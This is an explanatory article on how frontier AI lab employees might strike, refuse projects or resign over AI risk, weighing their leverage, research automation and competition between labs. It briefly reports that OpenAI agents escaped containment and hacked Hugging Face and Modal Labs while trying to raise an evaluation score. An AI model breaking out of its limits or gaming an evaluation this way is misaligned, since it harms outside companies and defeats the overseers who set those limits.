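# Persuading colleagues at an AI lab to stop work: the options, the risks and how employers respond

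## What withdrawing labour from a frontier AI lab can mean

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some of their employees think the work is too dangerous, or object to how customers use it, and ask whether they should stop and persuade colleagues to stop too. Employees withdraw their labour when they deliberately stop work, whether for a time, on certain tasks only, or for good. Examples include a strike, an engineer declining a single project, and a group resigning on the same day. Strikes and resignations are easily confused, but employees who strike want to keep their jobs, while those who resign must be ready to lose them.

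### Who works at a lab, and why some want the work to stop

A small group of senior researchers works out how to design and train new models. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that the best of them are in very short supply, and that competition has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A much larger group of engineers and product staff builds the systems around the models and turns the models into products. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put Google DeepMind's London office alone at 1,200 people.

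Contractors at AI labs can also withdraw their labour. In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers who guard the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorised a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The guards work for staffing agencies, and their dispute is over unfair labour practices. A headline about a strike at OpenAI can therefore refer to people who do not build AI and are not striking over it.

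Among the staff who do build it, the fear that gets the most public attention is loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do, according to a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times. Many of them also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and doubt that people could oversee it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

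Others object to what customers already do with the technology. Google and Amazon jointly supply Israel's government and military with cloud computing and AI under a contract called Project Nimbus, and in April 2026 Google announced a deal for classified work with the US Department of Defense. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over this military work (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She thinks attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*). Google denies that its technology harms civilians.

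Workers also fear losing their own jobs. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, counted close to 400,000 layoffs of tech workers between the start of 2025 and June 2026, and employers explicitly linked several of them to AI. Job loss is a concern even for people at the top of the field, because recursive self-improvement would automate their work too.

The workers' motive affects what a stoppage could achieve. A single employer can settle a dispute over severance pay or drop a military contract, but it can only partly address a fear of losing control of AI, because that fear concerns every company racing to build it.

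### The situation in autumn 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives", and some employees at several companies began urging their executives to pause development. That week Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, The Irish Times reported. The US government did not back him; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America could not pause because China would not, and President Trump called the alarm a "hoax", according to NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls*. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body to trigger a recognition ballot at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind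 Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Later that month *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a fast-widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it. Some insiders wanted training itself halted, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises Mills's reporting; both companies replied that safety measures might slow their releases.

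Lab staff get conflicting advice about what to do. In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, asked those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, urges those who stay to organise, with strikes as one option. The companies would rather keep the debate internal. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the firm has a lot of internal debate and that this is "a good thing", but that it bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology.

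### The forms of withdrawal

The forms below run roughly from mildest to most severe. The first, a petition, is related to the others but does not withdraw labour, because the people who sign it keep working.

| Form | What employees do | Who bears the cost | Can they undo it? | Demand it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Sign a joint statement and keep working | Signers, if managers hold it against them | Nothing to undo, though the names stay public or on file | A principle, or a request to a government |
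| Selective refusal | Decline particular projects or tasks while continuing other work | The project, and whoever takes over the tasks | Yes, by taking the work up again | Changing or dropping one project |
| Short walkout | Stop together for some hours or a day, with the end fixed beforehand | Both sides, lightly | It ends by itself | A hearing, or a public answer from management |
| Strike | Refuse jointly and temporarily to work, in order to win a demand and then return | Strikers lose pay and the employer loses output, for as long as it lasts | Yes, unless the employer has filled the jobs | A specific concession that management can grant |
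| Mass resignation threat | State jointly that they will leave together unless the employer meets a demand | Nobody at first; everyone if the employer refuses | Yes, until the deadline, at some cost in credibility | One urgent decision |
| Joint resignation | Leave together for good | Leavers lose pay and unvested equity (promised shares not yet theirs); the employer loses their skills | Only if the company rehires them | None, or one that the employer has already refused |

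A petition can have wide support and still put little pressure on an employer. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among the signers, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slower pace now. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* overstated their request by describing the letter as a call for a slowdown.

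Petitions against an employer's own conduct have a mixed record. Hundreds of DeepMind staff signed two petitions over military uses of AI, and management ignored both, an employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). At Meta, more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI models. Meta then let workers pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Bansal read this as a sign that the pushback had some effect.

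In a selective refusal, staff withdraw their labour from particular tasks and carry on with the rest of their work. DeepMind staff have considered doing this through "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work likely to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Alexander gives a more technical example in Astral Codex Ten. If OpenAI's managers ordered a switch to a "looped transformer", a model design that is harder to monitor, researchers could jointly decline to build it and ask colleagues at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company built it instead. When one person refuses, the task usually passes to a colleague, but the project stops if everyone with the necessary skill refuses.

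A walkout puts pressure on a lab mainly through the number of people who join and the publicity it gets, since the lab can make up a lost afternoon. The nearest case is the 2024 protests against Project Nimbus, which included sit-ins. Google fired 28 of the employees involved, by The National's count, so people can lose their jobs even over a brief action.

Public reporting up to the start of December 2026 contains no case of researchers at a frontier lab striking over AI risk. A DeepMind worker said in May that staff would discuss a research strike or a halt to Gemini improvements if management kept ignoring them. Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn that the labs "cannot afford strikes", but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

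A threat of mass resignation gives employees leverage only until they resign. After that, the company has already lost them and gains nothing by conceding, unless it wants them back. Alexander thinks that a dozen top researchers would get any lab to negotiate if they threatened to leave, but he infers this from their scarcity and cites no case in which it was tried. The departures that have drawn attention look like separate decisions. NDTV names Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Alex Turner of DeepMind, who left more recently.

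### Winning a concession and keeping one's hands clean

Stopping work on a task can be a way to press the employer for a change, or a refusal to take part in the work whatever the employer offers. The two can look the same at first, but only someone pressing for a change would resume the task if management agreed to it.

Liguori's case involves both principle and pressure. The day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, she combined sick leave and holiday to stop working, which she called a personal sick-out. She acted alone, on leave she was entitled to, and Biddle mentions no demand. This was a refusal on principle, and her resignation mostly was too. She told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to stay and was ashamed to work for Google. But she later regretted a missed chance to apply pressure, and HR NEWS quotes her as saying, "We should have gone on strike this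 year."

A strike has failed if a colleague finishes the abandoned task the next day, but someone who refused on principle has still done what she set out to do. Strikers therefore have to think about how many people will join, when to stop work and how fast the company can replace them. A person who only wants to avoid complicity can ignore all three, and may prefer to act quietly.

Unlike refusers, strikers also need a demand that a manager can grant and outsiders can check. Alexander suggests that employees hold companies to their promises of September 2026, for instance by demanding that they hire independent evaluators, with the same access as employees, by a stated date. "Stop building frontier AI" is a poor strike demand because a company that agreed would have little work left for many of the strikers to return to. Someone who believes the work should never resume is closer to a refuser,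 even on a picket line, and will split from the other strikers as soon as the company offers a compromise.

Employees can also bargain for a right to refuse work. The DeepMind organisers want each person to be free to decline projects on moral grounds. If they won that right through collective pressure, individuals could later refuse work without a campaign. According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts they work on. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also noted that British law limits union influence to matters such as working conditions.

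### Hard cases

A researcher who moves from training larger models to safety research at the same company has made a selective refusal if she asked for the transfer because she would no longer do the old job. If she moved only because the new job interested her more, she has not withdrawn any labour, although her old team loses just as much. The effect of either move also depends on what the safety team produces. Bengio argues that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, and that they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If her results mainly help the company ship sooner, she contributes about as much to the race as before.

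Whether a deliberate slowdown by employees counts as withdrawing labour depends on whether they are open about it. (In debates about AI, "slowdown" usually means that companies develop models at a lower pace; here it means employees holding back effort.) If a team says openly that it will do no work on a certain training run until the company brings in outside evaluators, that is a selective refusal with a demand attached, much like the research strike that DeepMind staff have discussed. If the members instead pretend to work normally and let deadlines slip, they have not stopped work or told the employer what they want. A covert slowdown may delay a project, but it is not a withdrawal of labour as defined here. It also carries an extra danger in this industry, because managers who notice the delay without knowing its cause may cut safety tests to make up the time.

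When someone resigns and urges others to follow, only the resignation is a withdrawal of labour. The appeal is an attempt to persuade. Coxon published his reasons for leaving, and several colleagues endorsed his concerns while keeping their jobs, as Curi reported, so only Coxon withdrew labour. If ten of them had arranged to leave with him, it would have been a joint resignation. If they had named a condition for staying, it would have been a mass resignation threat. The classification is less clear when people leave one at a time in the months after an appeal. They may all be responding to it, but they have not coordinated, they share no demand, and the company can fill each post before the next one falls vacant, so it makes more sense to count them as separate resignations.

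## How much a lab loses when researchers stop working

Employees' leverage depends on how much their employer would lose if they stopped work, compared with how much it would lose by meeting their demand. An employer who cares only about money concedes when the stoppage would cost more. If staff have only threatened to stop, the employer also has to guess how likely they are to do it, and multiplies the loss from a stoppage by that probability before comparing the two.

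In a hypothetical case, if forty researchers were certain to strike and the strike would cost the company $200 million, they could win a demand that costs $50 million, but not one that costs billions, such as ending a training programme. If managers thought the strike had only a one-in-five chance of happening, avoiding it would be worth $40 million to them, and they would refuse the $50 million demand too.

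The argument that lab researchers have a great deal of leverage is that the company would negotiate if they stopped work. Few people can do their work, so the company could not quickly replace them, and it is in a race, so it could not wait for them to come back. Alexander uses this reasoning to claim that a dozen top researchers could force talks. In Astral Codex Ten, he calls good AI researchers "nearly irreplaceable" and expects managers to avoid firing dozens of them at once even where the law allows it, partly because the firings would make national news.

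### Scarcity and pay

Pay is the best public evidence that researchers are scarce. Only the most elite researchers received the packages of hundreds of millions of dollars that Curi reported, but the labs compete hard for other staff too. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 (the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public) that competition for qualified employees is exceptionally intense, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relays a Fortune report. Anthropic had more than 600 open roles at the time, and base salaries for its staff software engineers ran from $350,000 to $850,000.

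High pay does not show how much a lab would lose in a strike. Labs pay researchers a lot partly to keep them away from rivals, and a striker who means to return does not go to a rival. Some offers may also be fairly arbitrary. When Meta was bidding for researchers in 2025, Amodei refused to match its offers. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, he argued that a person whose name Mark Zuckerberg happened to hit with a dart should not earn ten times more than "the guy next to you who's just as skilled". Amodei had an interest in keeping pay down, but if equally skilled people do work side by side, one can cover for the other during a strike.

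### Losing one researcher and losing a team

On this view, a lab loses little when one researcher stops working. It loses the difference between her work and her replacement's, plus whatever goes undone in the meantime. If the replacement is 95 per cent as good, the lasting loss is 5 per cent of her output.

The labs are also used to replacing people who leave. According to figures from the research firm SignalFire, cited by TechRepublic, Anthropic kept 80 per cent of the people it hired between 2021 and early 2023 for at least two years, Google DeepMind kept 78 per cent and OpenAI 67 per cent. OpenAI therefore lost a third of that group and was still one of the leading labs. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At that rate, a net gain of almost seven people a day, it could fill 40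 vacancies in under a week. However, many of the new employees were not researchers, and even a very good researcher needs time at a new company before she can run a large training experiment there.

The reply to this objection is that a whole team is harder to replace than the same number of people drawn from across the company. People who have trained several large models together know which experiments failed, why they chose certain settings and which odd readings they can safely ignore. Often nobody has written this down. If one of them leaves, the others can teach her replacement, but nobody can do that if they all leave at once. Alexander says frontier researchers are hard to replace "en masse" and thinks they may therefore have little to fear from an employer's power to replace strikers.

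The history of the labs gives this reply some support. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT some months before Anthropic released Claude, so losing the group did not keep it from releasing its best-known product. The departure hurt OpenAI more later, when the people it had lost became its closest competitor. Strikers who plan to return to their jobs would not harm their lab in that way.

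Departures may have hurt Meta more directly. By 2025, only three of the 14 researchers credited on its 2023 Llama paper still worked there, and TechRepublic mentions underperforming models among the company's troubles. But its report doesn't link the weak models to the departures or suggest that the researchers left together.

Shared knowledge also matters more in a resignation than in a strike. A striking team brings its knowledge back when it returns, so the employer can try to wait for the strike to end. If the team resigns, the employer has to rebuild the knowledge or do without it.

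### What a delay costs

Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Its revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, to $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was slow growth for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it largely to a period when its models compared badly with those of OpenAI and others.

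These figures give a rough estimate of the cost of a delay. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter is about 3 per cent a week, so if Anthropic's revenue had been a week behind its actual growth for the whole quarter, the company would have taken in about $500 million less. The true cost would probably be lower, because the estimate assumes that all the growth depends on new models arriving on time, but customers were also buying more of the existing ones.

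A lab could also lose money on idle equipment. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It must pay for much of its cloud capacity "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. During a researchers' strike, chips that serve customers would still bring in revenue, but chips set aside for experiments might sit idle.

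Still, labs accept delays when they see a reason to. OpenAI held back a new model in late September after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay its bills through a very long strike. A delay of some weeks is expensive for a lab, especially if rivals move ahead, but it does not threaten the company's survival.

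### Whether the employer negotiates

An employer with much to lose may still offer staff something other than what they want. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they were worried about what it would do with their inventions. They were among the hardest people in the field to replace, but Google gave them and their staff higher pay and larger share awards rather than independence, and they stayed. Garrison Lovely recounts this in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, citing New York Times reporting.

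Researchers at OpenAI have had some success in changing the company's political activity. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had openly criticised, Curi reported. Staff also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation, and it recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. This suggests that managers listen to staff who are hard to replace. But these concessions hurt the company far less than a delayed model would, and executives had other motives, since a political backlash against AI was growing and some regulation looked inevitable.

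Scarcity does not protect everyone, either. At least two of the three people whom OpenAI dismissed in October had worked on AI safety, according to NDTV Profit. In the best-known mass threat at a frontier lab, most of OpenAI's staff demanded the return of their chief executive in November 2023, so it is weak evidence about what a dozen people with a safety demand could achieve. Alexander's claim is plausible if the lab cannot build its next model without those dozen people and they ask for a fairly small concession, such as outside evaluators by a fixed date. It is much less plausible for any twelve well-paid researchers who want the company to stop training.

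### AI agents as substitutes for strikers

Employers in other industries replace strikers with other workers. A frontier lab might also use its own AI agents, which are among the best systems for carrying out long tasks with little human help.

Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it measures Claude's share of the code rather than its share of the work. If a researcher spends a week deciding what to test and Claude then writes the program in an hour, the project looks almost fully automated by this measure.

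Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development comes closer to answering the question. It reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work in this category, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. A model may misjudge how much another model contributed, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number. Even so, lenient rating alone can't easily explain such a steep rise within six months, unless the raters became more lenient over the same period.

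Neither figure measures the share of a striker's work that agents could take over. Claude was already leading its 26 per cent while the researchers were working. The loss from a strike depends on how much more Claude could do without them, and on who would supervise it. If each striker had been directing several agents, the lab would also lose that direction until a colleague took over.

OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, claimed on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", based on its own measurements. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities." Such a system could finish an experiment that a striker had already designed, but somebody would have to decide what to work on next.

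Other evidence suggests that the labs still need people. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour agent tasks that OpenAI counted as successes needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The study covered only two questions, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

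Anthropic's hiring also suggests that it still needs people. In its prospectus, the company partly credits its staff's use of Claude for letting it "scale with a smaller team", yet its headcount grew more than fivefold in 21 months. It also has a safety reason to keep people involved. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". A lab that replaced striking researchers with agents would have fewer people checking for such flaws.

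AI agents can take over much of the work of a striking engineer who mostly writes code to a clear specification, but much less of the work of a striker who chooses the experiments and judges the results.

### An invented example

Suppose 40 of a lab's 1,000 researchers stop work for 26 weeks while the lab is building its next model. The delay depends on how much of their work AI agents take over (none, half or 90 per cent in this example) and on where the 40 people worked. The table compares 40 people scattered across the lab with a single team of 40 whose work everyone else is waiting for. All the numbers are invented.

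| Share of the strikers' work that agents take over | Delay if the 40 are scattered | Delay if the 40 are one essential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 week | 26 weeks |
| Half | 0.5 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 90 per cent | 0.1 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

If the 40 who stop work are scattered across the lab, it loses 4 per cent of its labour. Over 26 weeks, that equals about one week of the whole lab's work (26 × 0.04). Agents reduce that loss in proportion to how much of the 40's work they take over. If the 40 are an essential team, the model advances only as fast as agents can do that team's work. Without agents, it stops advancing and the lab loses the full 26 weeks.

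In this example, the delay depends most on where in the lab the strikers work. Moving the same 40 people from scattered posts into one essential team multiplies the delay by 25 (1,000 divided by 40). Having agents do 90 per cent of the work instead of none cuts the delay to a tenth. Agents would have to do more than 96 per cent of the essential team's work before losing that team caused less delay than losing 40 scattered people with no agents to cover for them.

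The longest delay is 26 weeks if the lab finds nobody else to do the work. If managers could move colleagues into the essential team and have them working at full speed after six weeks, the longest delay would fall to six weeks. The colleagues would take longer to reach full speed if nobody stayed behind to explain the work.

The example leaves out several things that would shorten the delay. The lab may be waiting for chips anyway, in which case the strikers' absence causes no delay until the chips arrive. Few teams are so essential that all other work stops without them. Losing 40 people scattered across the lab is also a smaller loss than its normal turnover. A company that keeps 67 per cent of its recruits for two years loses about 18 per cent of them a year.

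### Is worker power near its peak?

Lovely thinks researchers have unusual power now because the companies cannot train better models without them. But they are working to automate research, and he warns them that if they succeed, "your leverage goes away first, then ours." Alexander urges staff to act soon for the same reason, and thinks recursive self-improvement could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

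The companies' plans fit this warning. Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are goals, and both companies have reasons to sound confident about them. Lovely and Alexander also have a reason to stress the warning, since they want researchers to organise and a closing window is a good argument for doing it now.

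Automation may at first increase employees' leverage. Suppose a project needs both agents and people, with agents doing 90 per cent of the tasks and people doing the rest. Each person then supports ten times as much output as before, so her absence holds up ten times as much. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express. This is consistent with each person's work mattering more, but average revenue does not show what the company would lose if a particular person stopped.

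But the few researchers left would be easier to replace in one respect. If a lab needs only 100 researchers instead of 1,000, it has 900 experienced people to call on, and many of them could do the remaining jobs. It can also keep the 100 whose views give it the least trouble, pay them even more, and train two people for each essential task. The remaining researchers' greater leverage would last only until agents could do the final 10 per cent of the work as well.

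Most staff will probably start to lose leverage soon, and engineers who mainly write code may already be losing it. The small group who direct the research could keep gaining leverage for some time and then lose it quickly. A company-wide strike is therefore likely to lose force earlier than a refusal by one essential team. Nobody can confidently say when leverage will peak, because that depends on when AI agents can do the last tasks that still need a person, and the available measurements mostly cover tasks that agents already do.

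### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares on 19 November 2026. The sale and a related private placement raised more than $107 billion. OpenAI's plans are less clear. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but by the end of September Altman had signalled that it would not go ahead because of growing safety risks. In November, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reported that OpenAI was expected to list as early as 2027.

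A company that is about to list its shares has reasons to fear a public dispute with its researchers. It has to describe its risks to investors, and regulators limit what it may say in public while the sale is under way. Anthropic cited those quiet-period rules when it declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), so its managers might have found it hard to answer strikers in the press. Staff can also contradict the prospectus. A commentary on The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger, it would contradict one of its own research leads, Hubinger, who has publicly estimated the chance that AI kills everyone.

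Anthropic did not play down the risks very much. It gave 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Two months after Coxon's public resignation, investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day. Expectations of the company's value had fallen in the weeks before, but The Paypers links this to a briefing on its finances and a drop in technology shares. A strike might have worried investors more than warnings from staff, since it would have threatened the next model directly, but nobody tried one.

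Anthropic's filing also lists a failure to retain key staff as a risk to its business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, counts this among the mundane risks. Companies commonly list everything that might go wrong, as an expert on listings told CBS News, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic's managers expect a walkout. OpenAI's filing is confidential, so the two can't be compared.

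Now that the company's shares are publicly traded, outside investors have little formal power to back the strikers, because the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote, according to The Tech Portal. Some employees hold special shares that carry votes on certain matters. Mowshowitz explains that these employees and the founders can together overrule the trust that elects most of the board, but the employees cannot do so alone. Strikers could still hurt the company by driving down its share price, which would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

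The listing has a stronger effect on the staff. Holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Until November they had few chances to sell. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, citing CNN, reports that Andrew Benson, whose firm Hill tracks the company's shares, thinks people had been reluctant to leave because they knew how much they would miss. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell up to another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results.

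Someone with a few million dollars saved can go without pay for a long time, which makes her threat to stop work easier to believe. Amodei is concerned that large financial incentives could make it harder to retain employees who are committed to the company's mission, according to an Axios report relayed by The Free Press Journal. But these employees still hold most of their shares, so a strike that lowered the share price would cost them money too. An employee with $10 million in Anthropic shares loses $1 million if the price falls by 10%, which may be more than she would lose in wages.

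## Whether a stoppage at one lab would reduce the danger

Employees might force their lab to stop without making anyone safer, because another company could build the same model a few weeks later. A strike that failed to move management could still do some good if it led a government to act.

### What has to be true

A stoppage at one lab makes people safer only if:

- the work raises the risk of a disaster;
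- stopping it delays that work across the industry, and not just at one company;
- somebody uses the extra time well;
- no less careful company or government fills the gap.

AI agents can do harm without a survival instinct. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident makes it harder to deny that the work is dangerous, as some people do. One reader of *Stop pushing the bus* (2023), a LessWrong post that called for a strike by AI researchers, objected that AI has no instincts and so no motive to do anything except "sit there" and follow instructions. But the incident is weak evidence about the chance of something far worse, and it doesn't make every job at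 a lab dangerous. An engineer who trains more capable models adds to the risk much more directly than one who maintains the billing system.

A stoppage that sets one lab back by six months may delay the industry by much less. Suppose the leading lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival and its researchers stop for six months. If the rival keeps up its pace, it reaches the leader's next milestone two months after the leader would have. If the lab that stops was not in the lead, the stoppage may not delay the industry at all. The delay could be somewhat longer if the rival had been copying the leader's methods and now has to work them out itself.

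The real gaps between labs seem to be about this size. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a joint stoppage, put the labs they considered untrustworthy two to five months behind the leader, then OpenAI. This is one person's rough estimate, based on scores on an index of AI capabilities and on how fast the leaders' scores were rising.

Extra time is valuable because safety research is slow. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. A sceptical reader of *Stop pushing the bus* replied that the world needs a breakthrough in safety research or a major change in policy, and that a strike provides neither. Others answered that a strike would allow time for both,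 and that politicians would take more notice of researchers who stopped work than of those who only sounded worried. The sceptic then agreed that a strike by all AI researchers would be worthwhile for the delay, but thought it unrealistic.

A two-month delay would hardly help a safety project that needs two years, but it might help a government that is already close to passing a law. The company may also make up some of the delay afterwards, since new chips keep arriving while the researchers are away and it can use them for a bigger training run when work resumes.

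### Rivals at home and in China

The most common objection to stopping at one lab is that the others will carry on. Even the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter accepted that no lab could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because all may be safer if they slow down together, but a lab or country that slows down alone risks losing the race. US labs and policymakers also fear that China would take the lead.

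Bengio rejects these arguments because he thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, so it would not help for the "right" one to get there first. This is a good reply if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, because such a system would be equally dangerous wherever it was built. It is less convincing to someone who mainly fears that an authoritarian government would use a controllable system to dominate others. Bengio also recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He means this as a warning, but it also supports people who doubt that a rival would follow a lab that stopped.

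Another reply is that Chinese labs might be willing to slow down too. A commenter on *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggested that a delay of a few weeks could hurt the top Chinese firms less than a leading American lab, especially if an agreement left them room to catch up. The commenter compared this to the SALT arms talks, in which the Soviet Union was slightly behind and still preferred a freeze to a race it might lose badly. But this is an argument for an agreement between countries. If the researchers at one American lab stopped work, a Chinese lab could catch up without giving anything in return.

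A lab can slow down alone for a short time, as OpenAI did when it paused its model training after the Hugging Face attack. But a pause of some weeks, which managers can end when they like, is much easier for a company to bear than a strike with no fixed end.

If the gaps between labs are a few months at most, a stoppage at one lab would probably delay the most capable models by weeks or a few months. The case for a stoppage therefore depends heavily on whether it persuades governments or the staff of other labs to act.

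### Whether refusal needs coordination at all

*Stop pushing the bus* argues that competition is not a reason to keep working. It asks readers to imagine a group of people pushing a bus full of children, including their own, towards a precipice and earning money for each step. It would make no sense for any of them to keep pushing just because the others would otherwise get all the money, since their own children would die too. Each of them can therefore decide alone to stop. The post proposes that researchers refuse to make AI more capable while safety lags behind, return to that work when safety has caught up, and stop again if it falls behind.

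One commenter pointed out that the stoppage would not really be a strike, since the employer has nothing to offer people who refuse the only work it has. The post's author agreed that the aim was not to win concessions.

Another commenter argued that the reasoning fails unless disaster is certain. A typical researcher might put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and know that her employer can easily replace her. If she stops, she loses her job and someone else pushes the bus, which nine times out of ten doesn't go over the edge. The commenter thought that stopping might well be altruistic and deserve applause, but said she still has an incentive to carry on. The author replied that pushing children towards a 10 per cent chance of a precipice is "also pretty harsh".

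A simple game with invented numbers shows why the probability matters. Two labs could each build a dangerous system, and the researchers at each lab decide as a group whether to continue or stop. The chance of disaster is the same whether one lab continues or both do. The researchers at one lab, called "ours" in the table, count a disaster as −100. They count an outcome without disaster as +20 if their own lab finishes first and 0 if the rival does. If both labs continue, each has an even chance of finishing first. If both stop, the score is 0.

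| What the labs do | Disaster 10% likely | Disaster 20% likely | Disaster certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | −1 | −12 | −100 |
| Only ours continues | +8 | −4 | −100 |
| Only the rival continues | −10 | −20 | −100 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If disaster is certain, the researchers never gain by continuing, and by stopping they save everyone if the rival stops too. *Stop pushing the bus* is therefore right that they don't need to know what the rival will do. If disaster is 10 per cent likely, they do better by continuing whatever the rival does. They score 8 instead of 0 if the rival stops, and −1 instead of −10 if it continues. But when both groups reason like this, both score −1, although they could have scored 0 by both stopping. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and each group would be tempted to break even a promise to stop together.

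At 20 per cent, the researchers prefer to stop if the rival stops (0 instead of −4) and to continue if it continues (−12 instead of −20). They have no reason to break a joint promise to stop, so they need only be confident that the rival will keep it. With these numbers, they would gain from breaking the promise only if the chance of disaster were below about 17 per cent.

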